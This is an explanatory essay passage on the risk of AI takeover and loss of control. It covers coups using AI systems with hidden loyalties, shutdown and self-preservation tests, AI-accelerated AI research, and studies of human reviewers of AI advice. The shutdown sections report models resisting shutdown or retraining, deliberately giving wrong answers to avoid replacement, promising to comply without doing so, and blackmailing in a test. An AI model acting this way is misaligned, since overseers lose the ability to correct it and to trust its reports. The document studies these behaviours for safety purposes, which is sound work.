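Bales points out that even if AI systems acquired great power, people would not necessarily lose theirs. Instrumental convergence gives a system reasons to seek the power to do things, which it can gain without reducing anyone else's power. The takeover argument also requires showing that the system would use this power against people or take what they need.

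Bales argues that an AI system might seek power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. Both reasons apply only in a middle range of capability, which he calls a Goldilocks zone. A weak system couldn't dominate anyone, while a very strong one might gain little from human work and face little threat from angry people. Even within the zone, trade might serve the system better than force, as it often does between countries, because people would fight back with whatever AI they still controlled.

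A very strong system could harm people by taking land, energy and materials, and how much it took would depend on its goal. A system that has one minute to advise on a single share trade needs very little, while one whose goal is to make as much money as possible, with no limit of time or place, could always use more. Bales considers it an open question whether AI will develop such unbounded goals, and he calls the existing arguments for radical disempowerment speculative.

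In one of his scenarios, people end up as comfortable spectators. Humanity keeps most of the Earth's resources, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation there. People run their own affairs but have no say in nearly everything else.

### How ordinary access becomes dangerous

People might also give an AI system the means to seize control without the system seeking them. Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability", in which a system has, or could get, enough capability, resources and permissions to cause a loss of control as soon as something goes wrong. People could create this state for ordinary reasons. An electricity company, for example, might let an agent read sensor data, then recommend repairs, and later reroute power at night when few engineers are on duty, because each step saves money and seems to work.

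Stix and colleagues compare this state to an assembled bomb that needs only a trigger. Misalignment could be the trigger, but so could a malfunction. For instance, when users asked the early language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 about one rare string of characters, the models explained the word "distribute" instead. Solving alignment would therefore not remove the danger. Stix and colleagues conclude that in this state "every deployment is a roll of the dice", and they advise limiting access and permissions before society reaches it.

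How much this should worry us depends on the odds, which they do not estimate. If the chance of a trigger is 1% a year, a loss of control becomes more likely than not within 70 years, but at 0.01% a year the chance over a whole century is only about 1%. A plain malfunction seems less likely than misalignment to cause a lasting loss of control, because a broken system would not normally work to prevent its own repair.

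Safety engineers use System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find such triggers in advance. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as intended. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to AI. An analyst lists the losses to prevent, draws the control loop, asks how each command could become unsafe, and then looks for causes. A command is unsafe if it is missing when needed, given when not needed, given at the wrong time, or applied for too long or not long enough. Barrett and colleagues think timing and duration could be especially difficult because AI can work much faster than the people controlling it.

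They sort the causes by the part of the loop where they arise. The bank that handed its lending decisions to a model can illustrate each part.

| Part of the loop | Possible failure at the bank |
|---|---|
| The managers' rules for acting | No rule says when to suspend the model |
| The managers' picture of the system | They think the model looks for everyone who would repay, but it has only learned to keep defaults low |
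| The lending system itself | The model meets kinds of applicant that were not in its training data |
| The means of acting | The off switch stops one copy of the model while another keeps deciding |
| The means of sensing | The default figures leave out people the model wrongly refused |
| Delays | Managers meet once a month, while the model decides 20,000 applications a day |

A misaligned system that ignores its off switch is only one of the failures in this scheme. Barrett and colleagues attribute it to the people in charge misunderstanding the system and assuming it had goals that it did not have. The method can help an operator find gaps, but it gives no probabilities. The analysis covers only a simple loop and leaves out people who deliberately subvert control.

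### A few people with loyal machines

A few people trying to seize control would not need a misaligned AI system. Today, anyone trying to seize a country needs many helpers, who can refuse. In August 1991, for example, a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed after elite troops declined to storm the Russian parliament. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies.

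The simplest way to seize control would be for a head of state or a general to replace officials and soldiers with AI systems that answer to one person. This could look like ordinary modernisation. An army might buy autonomous drones to spare its soldiers' lives, and a ministry might automate its paperwork to clear a backlog. If those systems took orders from the president alone, nobody would be able to refuse to cooperate when the president cancelled an election.

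The people who build AI could also give it a hidden loyalty. The head of an AI company might have systems trained to pass every security test and serve customers well, but to act for him when he told them to. Once governments and armies relied on these systems, he could take power without having held office. Inspectors may not find the loyalty if they can't follow how a model works.

A small group might also have sole access to the most capable AI systems for a time, and use them for strategy, weapons design, persuasion or hacking. This work would once have needed thousands of experts, any of whom could have exposed the group's plans.

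Most people would then be spectators, even though humans would still rule. This kind of rule might also be harder to reverse than earlier dictatorships, because the rulers would no longer need people who could strike, desert or revolt.

Better alignment would not prevent a coup of this kind and could make it easier, since the plotters need AI that obeys them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for hidden loyalties and share their best systems with several parties. They also want governments to buy AI for critical uses from several independent suppliers, so that no single company could turn all of it against the state.

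The plan could fail in several ways. Machines would have to replace nearly everyone whose refusal to cooperate could stop it, including the technicians who maintain them. A rival company or government with similar AI might resist. The plotters could also lose power to their own AI. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, responding to the coup report, argues that anyone attempting an AI-enabled coup would make it very easy for misaligned systems to seize power for themselves, because the plotter must rely on AI and can't easily use people to control it.

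### Tests of whether models accept shutdown and correction

Researchers can test part of the takeover argument by telling an AI agent to stop and seeing what it does. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues that Thorstad considers the most comprehensive of its kind. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, avoided shutdown and kept solving problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

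A team at Google DeepMind then told three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told the models that a more capable system would replace them. Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain much of the original result. Thorstad adds that the original result came from a single task in which nothing dangerous was at stake.

In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) tested far more situations. They took recordings of AI agents working on programming tasks, including sessions with real developers, and at various points inserted a request to stop. Each model could check whether the request really came from its operator. In 63,000 tests, the seven models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The open-weight model Qwen 3.8 27B reached 11.7% on one set, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol and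 Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%. When models gave a reason for continuing, they often wrote that the request looked suspicious, that the task came first, or that they had nearly finished.

Being able to check the request made a large difference. On one set of tasks, Fable 5 always stopped when it could check, but failed to stop in 23% of cases when it couldn't. Readiness to stop also carries a risk. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed genuine requests, but it also stopped for 26 of 32 fake ones that the researchers had planted in files it was reading.

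*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested harder cases, in which serving the user gets the agent itself shut down, replaced, restricted or retrained. In one scenario, a hospital pharmacy agent must file a safety report about its own faulty dose checks, and the report will lead to its deactivation. A simulated person leaves the decision to the agent, and a log records what the agent does. Across 15 models and 6,944 runs, agents acted to prevent, delay or reverse such changes in 26.4% of runs, and in 70% of those runs the necessary step never happened. The share of runs in which agents acted this way ranged from 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 64% for its older Gemini 3.1 Pro.

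The type of decision also mattered. Agents resisted most often, in 69% of runs, when the user asked them to give up access or computing power. This resistance could make it harder for people who are vulnerable to an AI system to regain control by withdrawing its permissions. Agents blocked the outcome less often when the stakes were lower, in 12% of runs when they faced restriction compared with 24% when they faced permanent deletion. They also often wrote misleading messages, and in 35% of the runs with resistance, the agent promised to comply but never did.

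Some of this resistance may be harmless or even sensible. Zhang and colleagues count an agent as resisting even if it protests and then complies, or hands the decision back to the person. Handing the decision back made up 43% of the resistance by Claude Haiku 5.5, which had one of the highest overall rates of resistance. Agents also resisted for the sake of other people. A coding agent asked to delete itself and its memory resisted in 10% of runs, but in 54% when the memory held the only copy of a free clinic's notes.

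In other comparisons, agents behaved differently when their own fate was at stake. They deliberately gave wrong answers on a knowledge test in 24% of runs when a high score would lead to their replacement and deletion, and in 5% when it would not.

Critics object that the scenarios are contrived and that models may recognise them as tests. Recognition can make a model look safer than it is. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails showing that a manager planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it said the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs in which it said it was being tested. In SurvAIval, by contrast, telling agents that they were in an evaluation lowered resistance only from 68% to 60%. Biyani and colleagues used recordings of real developers, which are also fairly natural. With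 the stop request included, AI judges rated them about as likely to be tests as to be genuine records of AI use.

Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking it to stop would score as fully compliant on any of these tests. They also tested only goals given to the models as part of the task, and misaligned goals acquired in training might produce more resistance. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to test the most dangerous behaviours realistically without taking irresponsible risks. The evidence may therefore be weak partly because of limits on what researchers can safely study.

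### Whether AI systems have stable goals

Some sceptics doubt that AI systems have goals in the sense the takeover argument requires. The shutdown tests give them some support, since a system with a firm aim of staying on would be unlikely to abandon it because someone reworded an instruction. Some philosophers go further and argue that nothing can have goals unless it cares about something, which they think requires a body and a place in a social world. Bales thinks this objection deserves some weight but isn't decisive, because future systems might meet the requirement and a weaker kind of goal might be enough to make a system dangerous.

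Thorstad questions whether AI systems would resist being shut down or cause a catastrophe even if they did have goals. A system may have many goals at once, including respect for what people want. Staying on could serve one goal but frustrate another, and a catastrophe would frustrate many. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something it has found on a walk but drops it when he asks. An AI system might similarly prefer to keep running unless someone asked it to stop.

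But a system can do damage without a stable goal of its own. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent with tools could do real harm even if it is only acting out a character that wants to survive. Customers also want agents that stick to a task for hours or days, so developers have a reason to make goals more stable. Thorstad's argument shows that having goals does not by itself imply that a system will resist shutdown. But the takeover argument rests on the claim that training will not reliably produce systems that respect human wishes, and Thorstad's argument does not refute that claim.

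Bengio and colleagues write that loss of control would require AI systems that can undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and are deployed in a way that gives them the opportunity. They do not estimate how likely this is. In February 2026 they found early signs of the relevant capabilities but no immediate risk from the systems of the time, partly because agents failed at long tasks. That reason has since weakened, because agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

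Bengio and colleagues report that experts still disagree. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues think the evidence is insufficient to tell whether the behaviour seen in today's systems would grow into a loss of control.

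## Models and measurements of AI speeding up AI research

How soon AI systems could outperform people at nearly everything depends partly on who does AI research. Until recently, people did almost all of it. If AI systems take over this work, better systems will arrive sooner and then do the next round of research even better. This loop, called recursive self-improvement, could bring AI to the level of ability that the takeover argument assumes. It would also leave people less time to respond at every later step, from delegation to dependence.

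### Good's intelligence explosion

In 1965, I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) quotes the passage in which Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

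Such a machine could design a better one, but whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. A machine that works twice as fast on a problem four times as hard takes twice as long to solve it. If each step went this way, progress would slow down even though every machine was better than the one that designed it.

Good started from a machine that already outperformed everyone, but AI can contribute to research well before that. Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, list several weaker forms of self-improvement in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. Models already generate some of their own training data and grade some of their own answers. Weston and Foerster wrote that AI rewriting its own code and architecture was still in its infancy, and that full recursive self-improvement was theoretical.

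### A growth model of the loop

Forecasters reduce Good's question to a single number, r. It applies to a developer that has a fixed stock of chips and uses AI systems to do all its research. Each time the developer's cumulative research effort doubles, its software level doubles r times. Cumulative effort is all the research the developer has done so far, and the software level is how much capability its methods get out of the chips.

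Because AI does the research, the effort per month is proportional to the software level, so each doubling of the level also doubles the monthly effort. But each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before, so it takes 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the length of each later one depends only on r.

| r | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | Time for five doublings (a 32-fold gain) |
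|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 2.8 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 5 years |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months | 9.9 years |

With r = 2, the intervals between doublings shrink so fast that the formula gives infinitely many doublings within 41 months. Software can't improve without limit, so the formula can only describe the start of an explosion. With r = 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly unless the developer buys more chips or finds another source of research effort.

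### Work that AI cannot speed up

An intelligence explosion could stall because AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose a project takes ten hours, with five hours of coding and five of everything else, such as choosing a question and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 5.5 hours. Even if coding takes no time, the project takes five hours, so the researcher can at most double her output.

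This limit holds only if AI doesn't speed up the other five hours and every project needs the same mix of work. The mix seems to have changed at Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code. If every project needed code and other work in fixed proportions, and the other work could at most have doubled, the company could have used only twice as much code.

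Some of the extra code went into jobs that nobody would otherwise have done. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to one class of error. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Economists often assume that one kind of work can partly make up for another. In the simplest such formula, if coding and other work are equally important and other work stays the same, eight times as much code gives √8, or about 2.8, times the output.

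Computing power may be a tighter limit. Researchers test many of their ideas by training models, and a chip that is running one experiment can't run another. In spring 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed the evidence for a speed-up in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He favoured an estimate that AI had made Anthropic's researchers 1.6 times as productive. Because progress also needs computing power, he reckoned that this would make overall AI progress only about 1.2 times as fast. On the most extreme view, extra research labour would add almost nothing unless the supply of chips grew faster too.

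### The length of tasks that AI can complete

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a model's ability by the length of the software tasks it can complete half the time, where length is the estimated time human experts need. Anthropic cites results of about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of the trend from early 2026, estimated that task length was growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

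A 50% success rate is a low standard for work that has to be right. Todd notes that at an 80% standard, Opus 4.6 could manage only tasks of about an hour.

The measure has also become imprecise for the best models. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the range is so wide because METR has few very long tasks and models can already do nearly everything in the test. For Claude Mythos Preview, a later model, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours. METR's newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), concludes that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

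Critics question how far the results apply to other work. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 97 of the 170 tasks in METR's test came from a collection in which about a third of the tasks had public solutions, so models may have seen some of the answers in training. The research group Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI ability since 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to verify may not have sped up as much. Much research is hard to verify, since nobody knows at the time whether a line of work will prove useful.

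### Asking and timing the people who use AI

Asking researchers is a more direct way to measure AI's effect on their work. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic believes the true gain was somewhat lower. Todd is more sceptical, partly because METR found that software engineers greatly overestimated how much AI helped them.

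Developers also use such surveys to argue that their models are safe. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that a survey the report relied on was weak evidence. The sample was small, the questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the report overlooked the possibility of AI greatly speeding up research before fully automating it. Based on other evidence, METR still agreed that the risk from the models in question was very low.

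A randomised trial avoids relying on people's impressions. In the first half of 2025, METR had experienced open-source developers do some tasks with AI and others without, and found that AI made them about 20% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) that this probably made AI look less useful than it was. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once, so METR could no longer tell how long each task took. METR judged the results unreliable and redesigned the experiment.

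The developers could presumably still program without AI, but enough of them refused to do so for a few paid tasks that METR no longer had a usable comparison. A company that wanted to take work back from AI would have to persuade people like them to do it themselves.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside measurement of AI speeding up AI research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the findings.

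The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judges that progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

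When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration isn't real.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It is confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models does not explain the speed-up, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

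Outsiders could hardly have detected this acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The faster trend becomes clear only with the scores of unreleased models included.

### What a doubled pace implies

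Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have much more than doubled the speed of the researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence.

Suppose a developer's capabilities used to double twice a year, once through more computing power and once through better methods, and now double four times a year while computing power grows as before. Better methods must then account for three of the four doublings, so they are improving three times as fast. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important and only labour has increased, tripling the pace takes nine times (3²) as much labour.

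Cotra allows for uncertainty and gets a range of 4 to 9. She then raises her estimate to about 10, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. She compares this to each researcher experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. Anthropic's staff informally report a similar figure of about 12.

The result depends heavily on the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, which METR considers possible, the same calculation gives about 2.6 times as much labour before any allowance for harder problems. That is still well above the 1.6 that Todd favoured in the spring. Either AI became much more useful within months or the more cautious estimates were too low.

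### Whether the loop can sustain itself

A faster pace does not by itself show that r is above 1. Suppose r is 0.7 and a developer's software has just taken 12 months to double. If the developer then quadruples its research effort once by handing its coding to AI agents, the next doubling takes 4 months instead of 16, and the two after that take 5.4 and 7.3 months. Software would improve much faster than before for a year or more, but the feedback loop would be too weak to sustain that pace.

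Estimating r requires knowing how much research effort a developer has put in and how much its software has improved as a result. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress but could not publish them. Tom Davidson, a co-author of the report on AI-enabled coups, has instead asked how METR's findings should change people's views of each part of the loop.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the loop into three stages. Better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first stage is much stronger than he had believed, because about two years' worth of ordinary progress seems to have produced a very large increase in labour. He is also slightly more confident in the third stage, since some of the recent progress may have come from improvements that were easier to find than expected.

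His view of the second stage, where computing power could be a bottleneck, has changed least. METR believes AI has sped up Anthropic's research, which could hardly have happened if extra labour were useless without faster growth in computing power. But computing power might cap progress at several times today's pace. Some methods might also work only in very large training runs, and researchers could not discover them without more chips. METR saw no evidence of a serious bottleneck over the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

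Davidson gives no value for r. He thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress more than it used to, but that "it could still go either way". He adds that if AI took over the research, progress would become much faster even if it did not keep accelerating. People could therefore have much less time to react whether or not Good's explosion happens.

### Choosing which experiments to run

People might keep control of research by choosing its direction while AI does the rest. Anthropic says large gaps remain between Claude and skilled people in choosing goals. But it argues that most progress in AI comes from routine work, in which researchers scale something up, see what breaks and fix it. So humans could keep making the important choices and still do only a small part of the work.

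AI's judgement is also improving. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour while working with Claude. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge preferred the model's idea 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had gone wrong, the results show that models improved, but not that Claude has better judgement than people overall.

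In another experiment, Anthropic had Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. The goal was to close the performance gap between the weak supervisor working alone and a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of it in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power. But people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

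An AI system that chose experiments well would get more useful results from each chip, which could partly relieve the shortage of computing power. But this benefit would also give developers a reason to let AI choose the experiments.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. According to Cotra's summary of the version in force since July 2026, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause.

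In early November, Anthropic wrote in its IPO filing that it might "imminently" meet this threshold. Cotra argued that, on METR's figures, it already had. On 10 November the company amended the filing to say it had met the threshold. It said it based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current models.

Counting expected progress lets a company take precautions before progress speeds up. It also makes the company's decision harder to check, because outsiders can't test a forecast until later, and Anthropic has kept the details of its forecasts private.

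### How faster research weakens human control

Faster research leaves people less time to test each new system. Suppose a developer needs three months to test a system properly, and each doubling in the growth model brings a new system. With r = 2, the first system takes 12 months, but the fifth takes three. From then on, each new system would be ready before the developer had finished testing the last. AI could speed up some of the tests, but people would then depend on AI to check whether AI was safe. Other tests, such as watching how people use a system over several months, cannot go much faster.

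People would also make fewer of the choices that shape each system. Anthropic expects that once Claude's code is as good as its staff's, they will stop writing code and only review it. If they can't review code as fast as Claude writes it, human review will slow the whole process. The insurance firms in the earlier example faced the same problem, and the one that checked less could charge less. Anthropic already has Claude check every proposed change to its code for defects. The company estimates that such checks would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. The checks make the code safer, but they also mean AI is reviewing AI's work. People might also find it harder to understand models that AI had largely designed.

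One anonymous Anthropic employee described days when "everything breaks" and they realised they had no idea what they had been doing. This is only one person's remark, but it shows how people could stop understanding a project while the work was going well.

Finally, the developer holds most of the evidence. Anthropic can count its own use of AI, but the public cannot check the count. METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, since publishing the methods could speed up the race that worries people, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it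 divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

In the public version of an earlier risk report, from August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and it added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to two. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

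### Keeping human researchers in the work

Weston and Foerster propose that developers aim for "co-improvement" instead of self-improvement, by building AI that is good at doing research with people. Developers would measure and train that skill as they now do with coding. People and AI would choose problems, design experiments and analyse errors together. Each would learn from the other, so human understanding would grow along with AI's abilities.

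In December 2025, Weston and Foerster argued that doing research jointly with AI would be faster as well as safer than full automation, because people and AI are good at different things and AI was not yet ready to do research alone. If that remained true, competition would favour keeping people involved. But people still did most AI research at the time, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to outpace people in more and more areas. Once human researchers slow the work down, a developer that keeps them will fall behind one that doesn't, unless a law or an agreement binds both.

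Co-improvement also leads to a superintelligent system that can improve itself. Weston and Foerster argue that people would have more chances to steer the process along the way. The value of those chances depends on whether people can still understand and change the research. A developer could test this by recording how often its researchers reject or alter an AI system's plan, and whether the research goes better when they do.

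## Experiments with people who supervise AI

People who delegate work to AI need not become spectators if they can catch its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether doctors, social workers, recruiters and others improve on the AI advice they receive.

### Approving a decision and making it

A system has a human in the loop if a person takes part in every decision, usually by approving or rejecting what the system recommends. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026), a study of recruitment, distinguishes a human in the loop from a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in, and a human out of the loop, who does neither.

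A person can approve a decision without really making it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS), argues that a decision is in effect automated if someone accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. It calls this "quasi-automation". In 2017, for example, police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that rated suspects' risk of reoffending as low, moderate or high. Officers had the final say on custody, but they frequently followed its rating.

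Frequent agreement doesn't show who decided, because the officers may have checked each rating and found it right. How people respond to wrong advice is more revealing. If a reviewer approves wrong advice as readily as right advice, her approval has no effect on the outcome. Experimenters can test for this by planting wrong advice in cases where they know the right answer.

Automation bias can lead reviewers to accept wrong advice, but they can also fail by rejecting right advice. Over time, they can lose the skill to tell the difference. Reducing one failure can increase another. For instance, a warning to distrust the machine may make people reject more of its good advice too.

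### Whether people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The paper reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

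Combining people with AI beat either alone when the people were better than the AI to begin with (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Cabrera and colleagues, for example, had people spot fake hotel reviews and classify pictures of birds.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

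Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, people get worse at supervising AI just as it starts to outperform them. The experiments used AI from 2023 or earlier, and AI now outperforms people on many more tasks.

Combining people and AI hurt performance in tasks that involved choosing between fixed options (g = −0.27). It seemed to help in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, but the gain was not statistically significant (g = 0.19). Most reviewers approve or reject recommendations, which is a choice between fixed options, so the negative result applies to them.

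### Why an employer might remove the reviewer

Suppose a system that decides benefit claims is right 95% of the time. Its reviewer corrects 30% of its errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its right answers. Out of 10,000 decisions, she corrects 150 of the system's 500 errors but overturns 475 of its 9,500 right answers, so accuracy falls from 95% to 91.75%. An employer who looks only at accuracy would remove her, and would also save her wages.

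The reviewer corrects 150 wrong answers, so review lowers overall accuracy if she overturns more than 150 of the 9,500 right ones, or about 1.6%. This limit falls as the system improves, even if she reviews in the same way.

| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after her review | Wrongful overturning at which review breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 82% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 91.75% | 1.6% |
| 99% | 94.35% | 0.3% |

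Her habits might change. A better system's remaining errors may be harder to spot, and *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a study of medical AI, warns that high accuracy can make people more likely to accept errors.

The reviewer in this example changes 625 decisions out of 10,000, so she is not a spectator. But she could most easily raise her accuracy to 95% by approving everything. An employer that judged reviewers by accuracy alone would therefore push them towards becoming spectators, even if it kept them all employed.

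### When people accept wrong advice

*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* describes three experiments in which 1,372 people answered reasoning puzzles and could consult an AI assistant. The experimenters secretly controlled whether the assistant was right. In the first experiment, compared with working without AI, people were 25 percentage points more accurate when the assistant was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

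Experts can make the same mistake as the general public did on these puzzles. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians in dermatology answered 16 questions each, first alone and then after seeing the answer of CORA, an AI system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

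When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 64.6% of the time. Physicians did so in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support CORA's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 where at least one did. Chanda and colleagues did not assign the citations at random, so the cases with misleading citations may have been harder. Still, a careful reviewer would check the sources, and these physicians often went wrong after doing so.

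The published rates also imply that CORA alone was right on about 88% of the 192 questions that three physicians each reviewed. CORA may therefore have been more accurate alone than the physicians were when using it, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of questions.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment in which 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI advice. The professionals were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one designed to be fair. EU Policy Lab (2025) concludes from this that human oversight alone cannot prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

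Experience gives limited protection against relying too much on AI. The EDPS paper cites a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and radiologists at every level of experience were susceptible. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that other medical studies have found that juniors and non-specialists accept wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. In recruitment, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* describes a study in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had better AI, apparently because they put in less effort, which the paper calls "falling asleep at the wheel".

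### When people reject right advice

People also ignore AI when it is right. Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard tested 227 radiologists on chest X-rays. By one standard measure, the AI alone outperformed 78% of them, but its advice did not improve their average accuracy. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* reports that the radiologists gave the advice too little weight, an error the team calls automation neglect.

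Goh and colleagues found a similar gap in 2024, in a randomised trial with 50 physicians. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* notes that GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Access to GPT-4 did little to improve the physicians' scores, and they could read its answers and still prefer their own.

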